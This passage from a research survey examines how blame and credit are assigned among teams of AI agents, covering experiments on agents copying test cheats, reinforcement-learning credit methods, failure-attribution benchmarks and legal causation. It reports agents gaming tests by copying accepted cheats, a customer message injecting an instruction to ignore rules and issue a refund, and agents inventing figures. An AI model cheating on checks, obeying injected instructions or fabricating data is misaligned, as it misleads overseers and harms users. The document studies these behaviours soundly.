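Part of the effect depended on how the system presented the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat copied it. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped most before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

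In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the ones with planted records because only the first cheater was assigned, and whether an agent saw any other cheating depended on what its neighbours had done. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents who worked on a second problem in the networks followed the rule.

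The experiments measure how exposure changes the rate of cheating, but judging one agent requires knowing what it would have done without the exposure. The bounds for counterfactuals under uncertainty give a partial answer. Suppose an agent cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, and the rates in the table apply to it. If it ran on gpt-4.1, the chance that it would have stayed honest without the example is at least 0.90. If it ran on gpt-5.6-luna, the chance is only between 0.54 and 0.58, because so many of those agents cheated without any example. The first cheater is therefore much more likely to be a but-for cause of the copying when the copying agent runs on gpt-4.1, although the first cheater did the same thing in both cases.

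Even if we knew the answer for certain, we would still have to decide how to divide responsibility. Every copying agent had the rule in its own instructions, so it still broke the rule, even if it was following an example. The people who designed the system also contributed. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. The experiments also count cheating as the outcome. To find the first cheater's effect on a later harm, such as a faulty program in use, we would have to trace each copied cheat to that harm and check whether it made a difference.

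In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so exposure didn't depend on an agent's existing inclinations. Real incidents lack this control. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which exploits seem to have spread through a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of them might have cheated without it.

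## Credit for learning and responsibility for harm

Reinforcement learning trains agents by rewarding them, which raises a question much like an investigator's about which actions led to the result. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961. If a reward arrives late, we have to work out which of many earlier steps earned it, and also which agents earned it if a team shares the reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues found that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but measure it in many different ways.

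### Credit over time

Most methods start from two averages. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if it follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of the action is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. In the deletion case, suppose the reward is −1 if the files are lost. Once the order has gone out, the expected reward is −1 whether Worker 1 deletes the files or refuses, because Worker 2 is ready to delete them. Worker 1's deletion therefore has an advantage of 0.

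Agents have to estimate these averages from experience, and luck can hide the effect of an action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has just met. Her team wins because one of them, Megan, is very good. A simple training method would reinforce everything Alice did. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't solve this, because Alice didn't know Megan's ability before the game and could only expect to win half the time.

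*Hindsight credit assignment*, a method from 2019, compares how likely the action was beforehand with how likely it looks once we know the result. If $G$ is the total reward that followed and $h(a \mid s, G)$ is the probability of the action given that reward, one version gives the action a credit of

$$G\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right).$$

If the result tells us nothing about which action the agent took, the two probabilities are equal and the credit is 0.

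Mesnard and colleagues' method, *counterfactual credit assignment*, credits an action with $G - V(s, \Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is information that becomes available later, such as Megan's ability. Once we know how good Megan is, we expect a win, so Alice gets almost no credit for it. This works only if $\Phi$ is independent of the agent's action in that state. Otherwise the method may attribute the agent's effect to luck, and the agent stops learning.

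The method was tested in a game where an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of random value, and then needs the key to open a door. A standard method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, because the apples obscured the small reward for the key. The new method learned much faster.

### Credit within a team

*Difference rewards* compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action $c_i$:

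$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ contains all the agents' actions and $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ contains everyone's except agent $i$'s. Someone has to choose the default, and calculating the second reward usually takes a simulator.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both problems with a method called COMA. During training, a single *critic*, a network that predicts rewards, sees the whole state and everyone's actions. COMA replaces the default with an average over what the agent usually does, given its history $\tau_i$:

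$$A_i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi_i(u' \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, u')).$$

In four small battle scenarios from the game StarCraft, COMA won more often than a version that subtracted the ordinary state value instead. With five marines on each side, COMA won 81% of battles and the other version won 71%.

A one-step example shows how this credit differs from blame and responsibility. Two agents share a file, and each decides whether to delete it without seeing the other's choice. Agent 1 deletes it 90% of the time and Agent 2 20% of the time. The reward is −1 if either deletes it and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives Agent 1's figure, then Agent 2's.

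| Run | COMA advantage | Difference reward (default: keep) | Marginal contribution | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both delete | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.02 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only Agent 1 deletes | −0.1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0.72, 0.02 | 1, 0 |
| Only Agent 2 deletes | 0, −0.8 | 0, −1 | 0.72, 0.02 | 0, 1 |

If only Agent 1 deletes the file, the actual reward is −1 and its usual behaviour would have earned −0.9 on average, so its COMA advantage is −0.1. If only Agent 2 deletes the file, its advantage is −0.8, because it rarely does so. The marginal contribution is the same in every run because it scores policies. It equals the agent's chance of being the only one to delete the file, which is 0.72 for Agent 1 and 0.02 for Agent 2. The degree of responsibility depends on the run but not on the agents' habits.

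If Agent 1 always deleted the file, its COMA advantage would be 0 in every run. Foerster and colleagues note that COMA's updates shrink towards zero as a policy settles on one action, which makes training more stable. Using the advantage to measure blame would excuse the agents whose bad habits are most fixed.

### Training teams of language models

Many language models train with much coarser credit. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ receives

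$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Every token in the attempt gets the same credit. As Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, points out, one wrong tool call early in a long task then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions that follow it. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language models up to July 2026, but only four are mainly for teams:

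- M-GRPO compares results across different teams to estimate each agent's contribution, and then applies GRPO to each agent's own output.
- Dr. MAS compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average, because a shared average can make training unstable when agents have different roles.
- SHARP samples groups of agents to estimate something like a Shapley value for each one.
- MAPPA has an AI evaluator score every action.

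Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, present C3, a method for assigning credit to agents' messages. C3 returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task several times with each one. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

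With four continuations per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A two-agent team solved 82.8% of a set of mathematics problems when trained with C3, 74.5% when trained with one score for the whole run, and 69.3% when trained with a critic. C3 was less informative at the start of a ten-agent chain, where different opening messages made little difference to the result.

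C3 requires the log to contain everything that affects what happens next, or a way to redraw any missing chance events. Zhang shows that otherwise we may be unable to tell which of two actions is better, however many runs we have. Suppose an agent chooses between the actions by following a hidden cue, and it always succeeds. Perhaps one action works whatever the cue is and the other works only with the right cue, but the log would look the same if their roles were swapped.

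*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists eight levels at which training could assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token. Few methods assign credit to individual messages or to the coordinating agent's decisions, such as whether to create another agent.

### Why credit is not responsibility

Credit only has to be right on average. We can subtract any number $b(s)$ from the credit for every action in a state without changing the average update, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

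$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. When both agents delete the file, a method that uses the raw reward gives each agent −1 and COMA gives each 0, but both methods train the same behaviour on average. Neither number is the correct judgment of that run. Even C3, like *Causal Agent Replay*, draws new chance events for each continuation, so it can't show whether a message changed the outcome of the actual run.

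The usual baseline is also wrong for judging conduct, since we normally compare what someone did with what they should have done. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lets the user choose the baseline. It applies the Shapley value to the actions in a run and scores a set of actions by how much the reward would differ if a baseline policy had chosen them. In training, the baseline is the agent's own policy. With that baseline in the deletion case, all three agents get 0 if we suppose that the Planner always sends the order in that situation. If the baseline is never to order or carry out a deletion, they get −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6, which match their Shapley shares of the blame.

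Li and colleagues also assume that chance events under different actions are independent. This is harmless in training because any decision process has a causal model of this kind with the same best policy. The assumption would matter in judging a single case, such as the patient for whom drug A failed, because independence is only one of several possibilities that fit the data.

Training can tolerate unfairness to individual actions. If GRPO penalizes a correct step in a failed attempt, it can reward the same step in later successful ones. A person punished once for someone else's mistake gets no such correction.

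Averaging also accounts for what the agent knew, but only over many runs. A sensible decision that turns out badly gets negative credit in that run but positive credit in most other runs where the agent has the same information. Zhang distinguishes poor decisions from cases where the agent lacked essential information and from reasonable attempts to gather it, and notes that most current methods don't separate the three. The degree of blame, by contrast, takes the agent's beliefs into account within a single case.

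Credit and responsibility are more alike in how they treat control and excuses. Both are usually 0 if the action could not have affected the outcome. Mesnard and colleagues' requirement that $\Phi$ be independent of the action also resembles a familiar limit on excuses. Drivers, for example, can't blame the darkness if they switched off their own headlights. But credit doesn't account separately for duty. In Vaid's experiments, an agent could cheat to pass a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. If training rewarded passing the test, the agent would get positive credit for breaking the rule.

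### Blame as a way to improve conduct

Some philosophers would say this contrast misses the purpose of blame, which they see as a kind of training signal. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whose motives punishment or reward should act on, and J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961.

The idea is attractive for software because an operator mostly wants to know what to change. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat finding the source of a failure as a way to narrow the search for improvements to a team of agents. They argue that a diagnosis has limited practical value if nobody can act on it. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that their rules for dividing blame are meant to evaluate agents, not to help them learn, but their axiom of performance monotonicity is partly forward-looking because it protects agents that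 improve.

A common objection is that this view would justify blaming an innocent person whenever doing so improved behaviour. Defenders of the view can reply that we should judge the whole practice of blaming, because people have little reason to behave well if they get blamed whatever they do. Training groups of AI agents offers some support. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a persistent problem with "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on their teammates. Researchers have responded by estimating how much each agent influences the others, so that credit depends more on what each one did. Creating good incentives can therefore require much the same information as treating each agent fairly.

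They can still conflict. If the operator in the deletion case were about to retire Worker 1, blaming Worker 1 would improve nothing, even though it deleted the files. P. F. Strawson objected in 1962 that theories of this kind treat people as things to be managed and leave out the resentment and gratitude we feel towards those who harm or help us. A more defensible version uses future benefits to choose the rules of responsibility and then applies those rules to what actually happened, which still requires an account of actual causation.

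### Training agents not to cause harm

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, builds a judgment about causes into the reward. In one example, Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. A safe site is worth 10 points. An unsafe site is worth 20 because it is easier to reach, but his campfire there will burn the forest down. A fire subtracts 100 points, and a pyromaniac will burn the forest down even if Albert doesn't. The total is therefore −90 for the safe site and −80 for the unsafe one, so an ordinary agent learns to start the fire.

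Herlau's method finds the actual causes of the fire with the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition. It then measures how far the agent's actions brought each cause forward in time:

$$B = 1 - \frac{T(s,a)}{T^+(s)}.$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the expected number of steps until that cause occurs if the agent takes action $a$, and $T^+(s)$ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved. $T^+$ also accounts for earlier states, so good behaviour after a dangerous act doesn't remove the blame unless it makes the situation safe again. The penalty for the fire is 100 times the largest $B$ among its causes.

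In the experiment, $B$ was 0.989 for the agent's own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. With these penalties, the safe site is worth about 10 points and the unsafe site about −79. The trained agents chose the safe site and averaged −90.0 on the original scale, while ordinary agents averaged −80.0. When actions sometimes had no effect, $B$ for the unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, but the agents still preferred the safe site.

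This is a small test with one learning agent and a causal model that Herlau supplied. A critic who cares only about results could object that the agent gives up ten points and the forest still burns. The formula also goes further than Herlau's principle that agents aren't to blame for events they didn't cause, because it would penalize the agent for not calling the police if a call could have delayed the pyromaniac.

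Herlau says the choice between definitions of cause makes little practical difference. But if both fires are lit, the unsafe campfire is only part of a cause under the 2015 version, like the lightning in Halpern's forest fire. A trainer using that version would have to decide whether being part of a cause deserves a penalty.

A penalty for being an actual cause of harm could help in the deletion case. Penalties based on how much harm each agent could have avoided, as in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, would be 0 for both workers, because neither can save the files alone. The actual-cause penalty would teach Worker 1 to refuse, even though Worker 2 would then delete the files. Worker 2 would now be the cause, so it would learn to refuse too, and the files would survive the faulty order. Until Worker 2 learns this, however, Worker 1 could avoid its penalty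 by refusing without warning anyone, leaving Worker 2 to delete the files.

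## Finding the decisive step in a run

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers usually have a log and want to know which step to fix. The log often contains several errors, including some that the team later corrected, so the developers need a rule for deciding which ones mattered.

### Five rules applied to one failed report

Suppose four agents write a report. At step 1, a searcher gathers the data but misses a figure. At step 2, an editor arranges the notes without error. At step 3, a writer invents the missing figure. At step 4, a checker fails to notice, and the report goes out with the false figure.

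The searcher misses a figure one time in four. When a figure is missing, the writer invents it four times in nine and otherwise leaves it out, which does no harm. The writer never invents a figure when the data are complete. The checker misses an invented figure nine times in ten. The chance of a good report starts at 0.9, falls to 0.6 when the searcher misses a figure, stays at 0.6 after the editing, falls to 0.1 when the writer invents the figure, and reaches 0 when the checker approves it.

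One rule is to blame the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the decisive error. A complete search would have saved the report, so the searcher made the decisive error. But correcting the writer's or the checker's error would have saved it too. All three errors are but-for causes, and the searcher's counts as decisive only because it came first.

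Under a second rule, the decisive step is the last missed chance of recovery, which was the check. Under a third, it is the step after which failure was certain, which in this run is also the check. These two rules can give different answers. If the checker never caught invented figures, failure would be certain in practice as soon as the writer invented one, so the third rule would pick the writer's step. The second would still pick the check, because catching the figure was the checker's job. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It formally defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails, but it also attributes a missed check to the agent who should have made it.

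A fourth rule divides responsibility in proportion to how much each step lowered the chance of success. The search lowered it by 0.3, the writing by 0.5 and the check by 0.1.

The fifth rule uses the Shapley value, with steps in place of agents. We score each set of steps by keeping those steps as they were and letting the agents choose again at the others. This raises the writer's share because, once the writer has invented a figure, it makes no difference whether the search was complete. The search therefore adds nothing in the orders where the writing step is added before it.

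| Rule | Search | Editing | Writing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction saves the run | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last missed chance of recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Step after which failure was certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Drop in the chance of success | 33% | 0 | 56% | 11% |
| Shapley value over steps | 17% | 0 | 76% | 7% |

A developer could use any of these rows to decide what to repair. But in this team, a perfect searcher, a writer that never invents figures, or a perfect checker would be enough to prevent every such failure. The best repair is therefore the cheapest one, and the rules don't include cost.

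### Causes as changes in the odds

Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, build a theory of causation on changes in the odds. They define the *grit* of a bad event as the lowest chance of it that anyone could still achieve by acting as well as possible from then on. An earlier event is a cause if it meets three conditions:

- it ends before the bad event begins;
- it raises the expected grit, which then stays above its earlier level until the bad event occurs;
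- the variables that changed in it contributed to the rise, and by more than the other variables did to reduce it.

The contributions of all the variables add up to the total change in grit. Fatemi and Gowda treat grit as a value function and learn it from recorded data, so they don't need a causal graph.

In one test of the method, a simulated patient with diabetes received meals and two doses of insulin, and their blood sugar fell dangerously low. Both doses raised the grit, but after the first dose it fell back to its earlier level before the emergency, so the method counted only the second dose as a cause. This seems right, and we would want to treat an error that a team later corrected in the same way.

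In another test, a player of the video game Pong lost a point without moving the paddle. The method found the last frame at which moving it could have helped, and the frame after which losing the point was certain. But it identified the ball's movements as the causes, because the theory defines an event as a change in some variable, and a player who stands still produces no event. The theory is therefore awkward to apply to omissions, such as a missed check.

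Grit also assumes the best possible conduct afterwards, while the numbers for the report assumed the agents' usual conduct. If a careful checker could have caught any invented figure, grit would stay at 0 until the check at step 4, when it would jump to 1. The assumption also matters in the deletion case. The Planner's order makes the loss certain given how the workers actually behave, but grit rises only at Worker 1's deletion, the same action that gave Worker 1 active responsibility.

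### The Who&When benchmark

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a collection of 184 logs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer real-world questions. In 126 of them, a program had assembled the team for that particular question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web surfer. Three experts labelled the logs with the agent responsible, the decisive step and the reason.

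Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model, GPT-4o, to find the mistake. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or asked it which half of the log contained the mistake and repeated the question on that half. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of team, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the question the team was working on.

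| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from different methods, and the step figure is barely better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. But across the Magentic-One logs as a whole, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough for a developer choosing which agent to improve.

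### Newer methods and fuller logs

Two methods from 2026 first turn the log into a graph of which steps depend on which. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list suspicious steps, link them to the steps they depend on and propose a decisive error. It then examines the neighbouring steps in the graph and estimates how correcting each one would change the final answer.

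*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides the run into subtasks and works out what a correct result for each would have looked like. It then searches backwards for the source of the failure, ruling out any error that the team later corrected. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving the same order despite repeated failures. If it tries sensible alternatives and the agent carrying them out keeps failing, that agent is responsible.

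The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method found in Who&When.

| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o with the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| One step at a time, average of six newer models | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA, average of the same six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |

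This is clear progress, although the rows aren't strictly comparable because they use different language models. Neither graph method re-runs the team to check whether its proposed correction would have worked.

Other researchers train a model specifically to find errors. *AgenTracer* (2025) made training examples by planting faults in runs and by replaying failed runs with corrections. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared AgenTracer with newer methods on coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. AgenTracer found the right step in 22.4% of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no special training in 32.7%, and the paper's own trained model in 63.3%. The last figure is much higher than any in the table above, but it comes from a different set of runs. A planted fault also gives a run one known error, which may be easier to find than the source of a natural failure.

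*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the type of error, giving a language model a list of possible failures, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements". The model classifies each failure as supported, contradicted or left open by the whole run, then names the agent responsible for each supported one. This is meant to catch failures that no single agent's messages reveal, such as poor coordination.

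VerifyMAS doesn't identify a step, so its results can't go in the same table. Qiao and colleagues use F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Who&When, the method raised GPT-4.1's score for error types from 7.0 to 13.1, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for naming the agent from 55.6 to 43.3. No version scored above 7.4 for identifying both the agent and the error type.

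Better logs help as much as some of these methods do. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers couldn't reliably tell from the log which agent was at fault. In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs and a working copy of each system. A GPT-4o investigator that could look up any part of the log found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, it found the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. Early errors remained hard to find even with better logs. In Magentic-One, the investigator located 8% of errors in the first third of the run and 52% of errors in the last third.

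Most of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. But a stronger model doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o in three of four comparisons.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

An investigator with a working copy of the system can test a step instead of only reading about it. *Causal Agent Replay* does this as follows:

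1. Restore the exact state before the step, including the instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages.
2. Have the same model choose its action again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with every later agent also choosing afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of failures with what happened in the original run.

In the report example, the new runs succeed 90% of the time if we redraw the search, 60% if we redraw the editing or the writing, and 10% if we redraw the check. The editor made no mistake, but redrawing the editor's step often saves the report because the writer's step is then redone too. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show where the error was. We can recover the drops of 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 0.1 by subtracting the next step's figure from each one.

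*Causal Agent Replay* instead picks the latest step that still has a clear effect, which here is the check. With only ten replays, though, there is a 35% chance that redrawing the check never saves the report, and the method would then pick the writer.

The method's main example shows why the latest effective step can be a sensible choice. A customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, but by then it has already decided, and redrawing the steps after the decision doesn't prevent it. An investigator can also use the method to edit the customer's message, force a particular action or substitute another model.

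Like COMA's credit, redrawing misses mistakes that an agent always makes. In the deletion case, redrawing any agent's action gives the same run, so the method finds no cause. To find one, an investigator would have to force a different action.

Testing steps one at a time can also double-count when a failure requires two errors. In one simulation of such a failure, each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step, and so the second as well, lowers the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, more than the 0.91 from redrawing both steps. The exact Shapley value is 0.455 for each step, and the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. The method has passed such tests only on artificial models with known answers, and it needs simulated tools because an investigator can't keep issuing real refunds.

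*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a better one instead of redrawing it. It gives a language model the earlier steps and the reason for the failure, and the model proposes three small corrections to the step. The method then works out how the run would continue after each correction. If any of them makes the run succeed, the step counts as responsible, and the smallest successful correction becomes the suggested repair. Across four benchmarks, this repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

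This test finds steps at which someone could have saved the run, which may not be where it went wrong. If the editor had added a note saying "one figure is missing, do not guess it", the report might have been fine. The editor's step would then count as responsible, although the editor made no mistake. Luck can also make a faultless step count as responsible. If the later agents choose again in each replay, a replay from the editor's step succeeds 60% of the time even with a useless correction, so at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time. A fair test would compare the corrected replays with uncorrected ones.

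On the two web-search benchmarks, the repairs were also predictions, because a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each benchmark and found that about 91% and 86% were right. The model proposing the corrections also saw the correct answer to the task, with instructions not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, performance on one of these benchmarks fell by 21 percentage points. The full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures there, so much of its success seems to have depended on seeing the answer.

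### Failures with more than one root cause

Chen and colleagues also tried replay on TraceElephant. They steered an agent away from its suspected mistake and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They didn't require the whole run to succeed, partly because many failures came from the system's design, so correcting one step might not save the run. Such failures are a problem for the idea of a decisive error, which assumes that one correction would have been enough.

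Overdetermined failures cause a similar problem. Suppose two writers independently put false figures into a report, and either figure is enough to ruin it. Correcting one figure alone doesn't save the report, so neither error is decisive. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition avoids this result by also correcting all later actions. Correcting the first writer's error then corrects the second's too, so only the first error is decisive, although both writers did the same thing.

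The other methods divide responsibility differently in this case. The chance of success falls to 0 with the first false figure, so the rule based on drops assigns all responsibility to the first writer. DCFA corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the run and measures how much each correction improves the answer. If the report stays equally bad until both figures are right, all the improvement comes with the second correction, so DCFA assigns all responsibility to the second writer. The Shapley value gives each writer half if they were equally likely to make the mistake. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two false figures are a joint cause, which a benchmark with one label per run can't record.

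Wang and colleagues, who developed DCFA, allow for joint errors. If no single correction is enough, they choose the one that would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When log, a team had to find the missing character in a short program in the language Unlambda. The web surfer returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on without checking, and the assistant made up a solution from them. DCFA chose the assistant's step, which matched the experts' label. That may well be the best single choice, but a developer who saw only that step wouldn't learn that the search had also failed and that the orchestrator hadn't checked its results.

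### How reliable the labels are

The accuracy figures for Who&When and TraceElephant depend on labels that people made by reading logs. The three Who&When experts spent about 84 hours labeling and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, which they discussed until they agreed. Under the formal definition, they were supposed to choose the earliest decisive error, but Zhang and colleagues also describe them as selecting the most severe mistakes and admit that severity can be subjective. In the report example, an expert looking for the most severe mistake might choose the invented figure instead of the incomplete search.

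For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured how much the experts agreed before any discussion. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the runs and settled on a single label for each, but other labels may also have been reasonable.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements instead. Three experienced engineers independently judged every step in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one of them marked as a cause of failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one engineer might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

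These percentages count steps rather than runs. The engineers could agree on the main error in a run and still mark different minor ones, so it doesn't follow that they disagreed about the main cause more than half the time. Still, the figures show that a label naming a single step leaves out much of what experts consider relevant.

In and colleagues rank the steps by how many engineers marked them, and score a language model by how closely its ranking matches, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5, run three times on each log, scored 0.79 for automatically assembled teams and 0.44 for Magentic-One, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining models from different companies worked better still. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated the models' ability, which is plausible because a model got no credit for choosing a reasonable step other than the labelled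 one. But a ranking score also gives partial credit that step accuracy doesn't, so the two measures are hard to compare. A model that ranks steps as the engineers do may also repeat their mistakes.

The benchmarks define the decisive step differently. In the report example, the right answer would be the searcher under Who&When's formal rule and the checker under TraceElephant's, so a change to a method could raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on the other. Because TraceElephant includes working copies of its systems, researchers could test its labels by correcting the labelled step, running the remaining steps many times and comparing the results with uncorrected replays. They could then record every step whose correction helps, and by how much.

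## Legal causation and accountability for harms by interacting AI agents

Courts were dividing responsibility among several wrongdoers long before anyone proposed a formal definition of responsibility. In common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Lawyers divide causation into two parts. *Cause in fact* concerns whether the breach made a difference to the outcome. *Proximate cause*, or remoteness, concerns whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach for the defendant to be liable.

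### Cause in fact and proximate cause

Courts normally decide cause in fact with the but-for test. In an English case from the 1960s, a night watchman drank tea containing arsenic and went to a hospital, where the doctor on duty declined to see him. The watchman died. The hospital had breached its duty, but the claim failed because prompt treatment probably would not have saved him.

The formal version of the test accepts any available alternative that would have prevented the outcome, but a court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether keeping to the speed limit would have avoided the collision, not whether staying at home would have. A claimant normally recovers full damages by showing that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the breach, and nothing if the evidence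 falls just short of that.

US courts developed the *substantial-factor test* for cases of overdetermination. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a railway was liable when a fire from its engine had merged with another fire, if the engine's fire was a substantial element in the damage. The test is close to the NESS test and to Halpern's idea of being part of a cause. But it lets a jury ignore a contribution that seems too small to matter, whereas those formal definitions set no minimum size. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, dropped the phrase "substantial factor" in 2010 in favour of the but-for test and a separate rule for causes that were each sufficient.

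Courts sometimes consider a backup cause when setting damages. In a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire and died from the shock. The court held that the company could be liable, but that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the damages had to be based on the life he would have had without the shock. A backup cause also lowers the degree of responsibility, but that measure depends on how many changes are needed to make the outcome depend on the cause, not on how much the victim lost.

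Worker 1's operator could try the same argument in the deletion case, since the files were about to be deleted anyway. A court might well reject it, because the backup cause was another agent's wrongful act rather than an accident. If the argument succeeded, the owner might recover nothing from either worker's operator, since Worker 2 deleted nothing.

The degree of blame, calculated with the beliefs the agent ought to have had, is the closest formal notion to proximate cause. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. They answer yes or no, whereas the degree of blame is a number, and they do not require that the defendant could have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

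### A badly parked truck and a drunk driver

A later act by somebody else sometimes breaks the legal link between a breach and the harm. The High Court of Australia considered such an *intervening act* in *March v Stramare* (1991). One night in 1985, a worker parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide to unload fruit and vegetables, leaving its hazard and parking lights on. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into the back of it and sued for his injuries. The trial judge held the worker and his employer 30% responsible and March 70%. An appeal court held that March's injuries were entirely his own fault, but the High Court restored the trial judge's decision.

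Let $T = 1$ if the truck is badly parked and $D = 1$ if the driver is drunk. If a sober driver would have seen the lights, the equation for the crash is

$$\text{crash} = T \times D.$$

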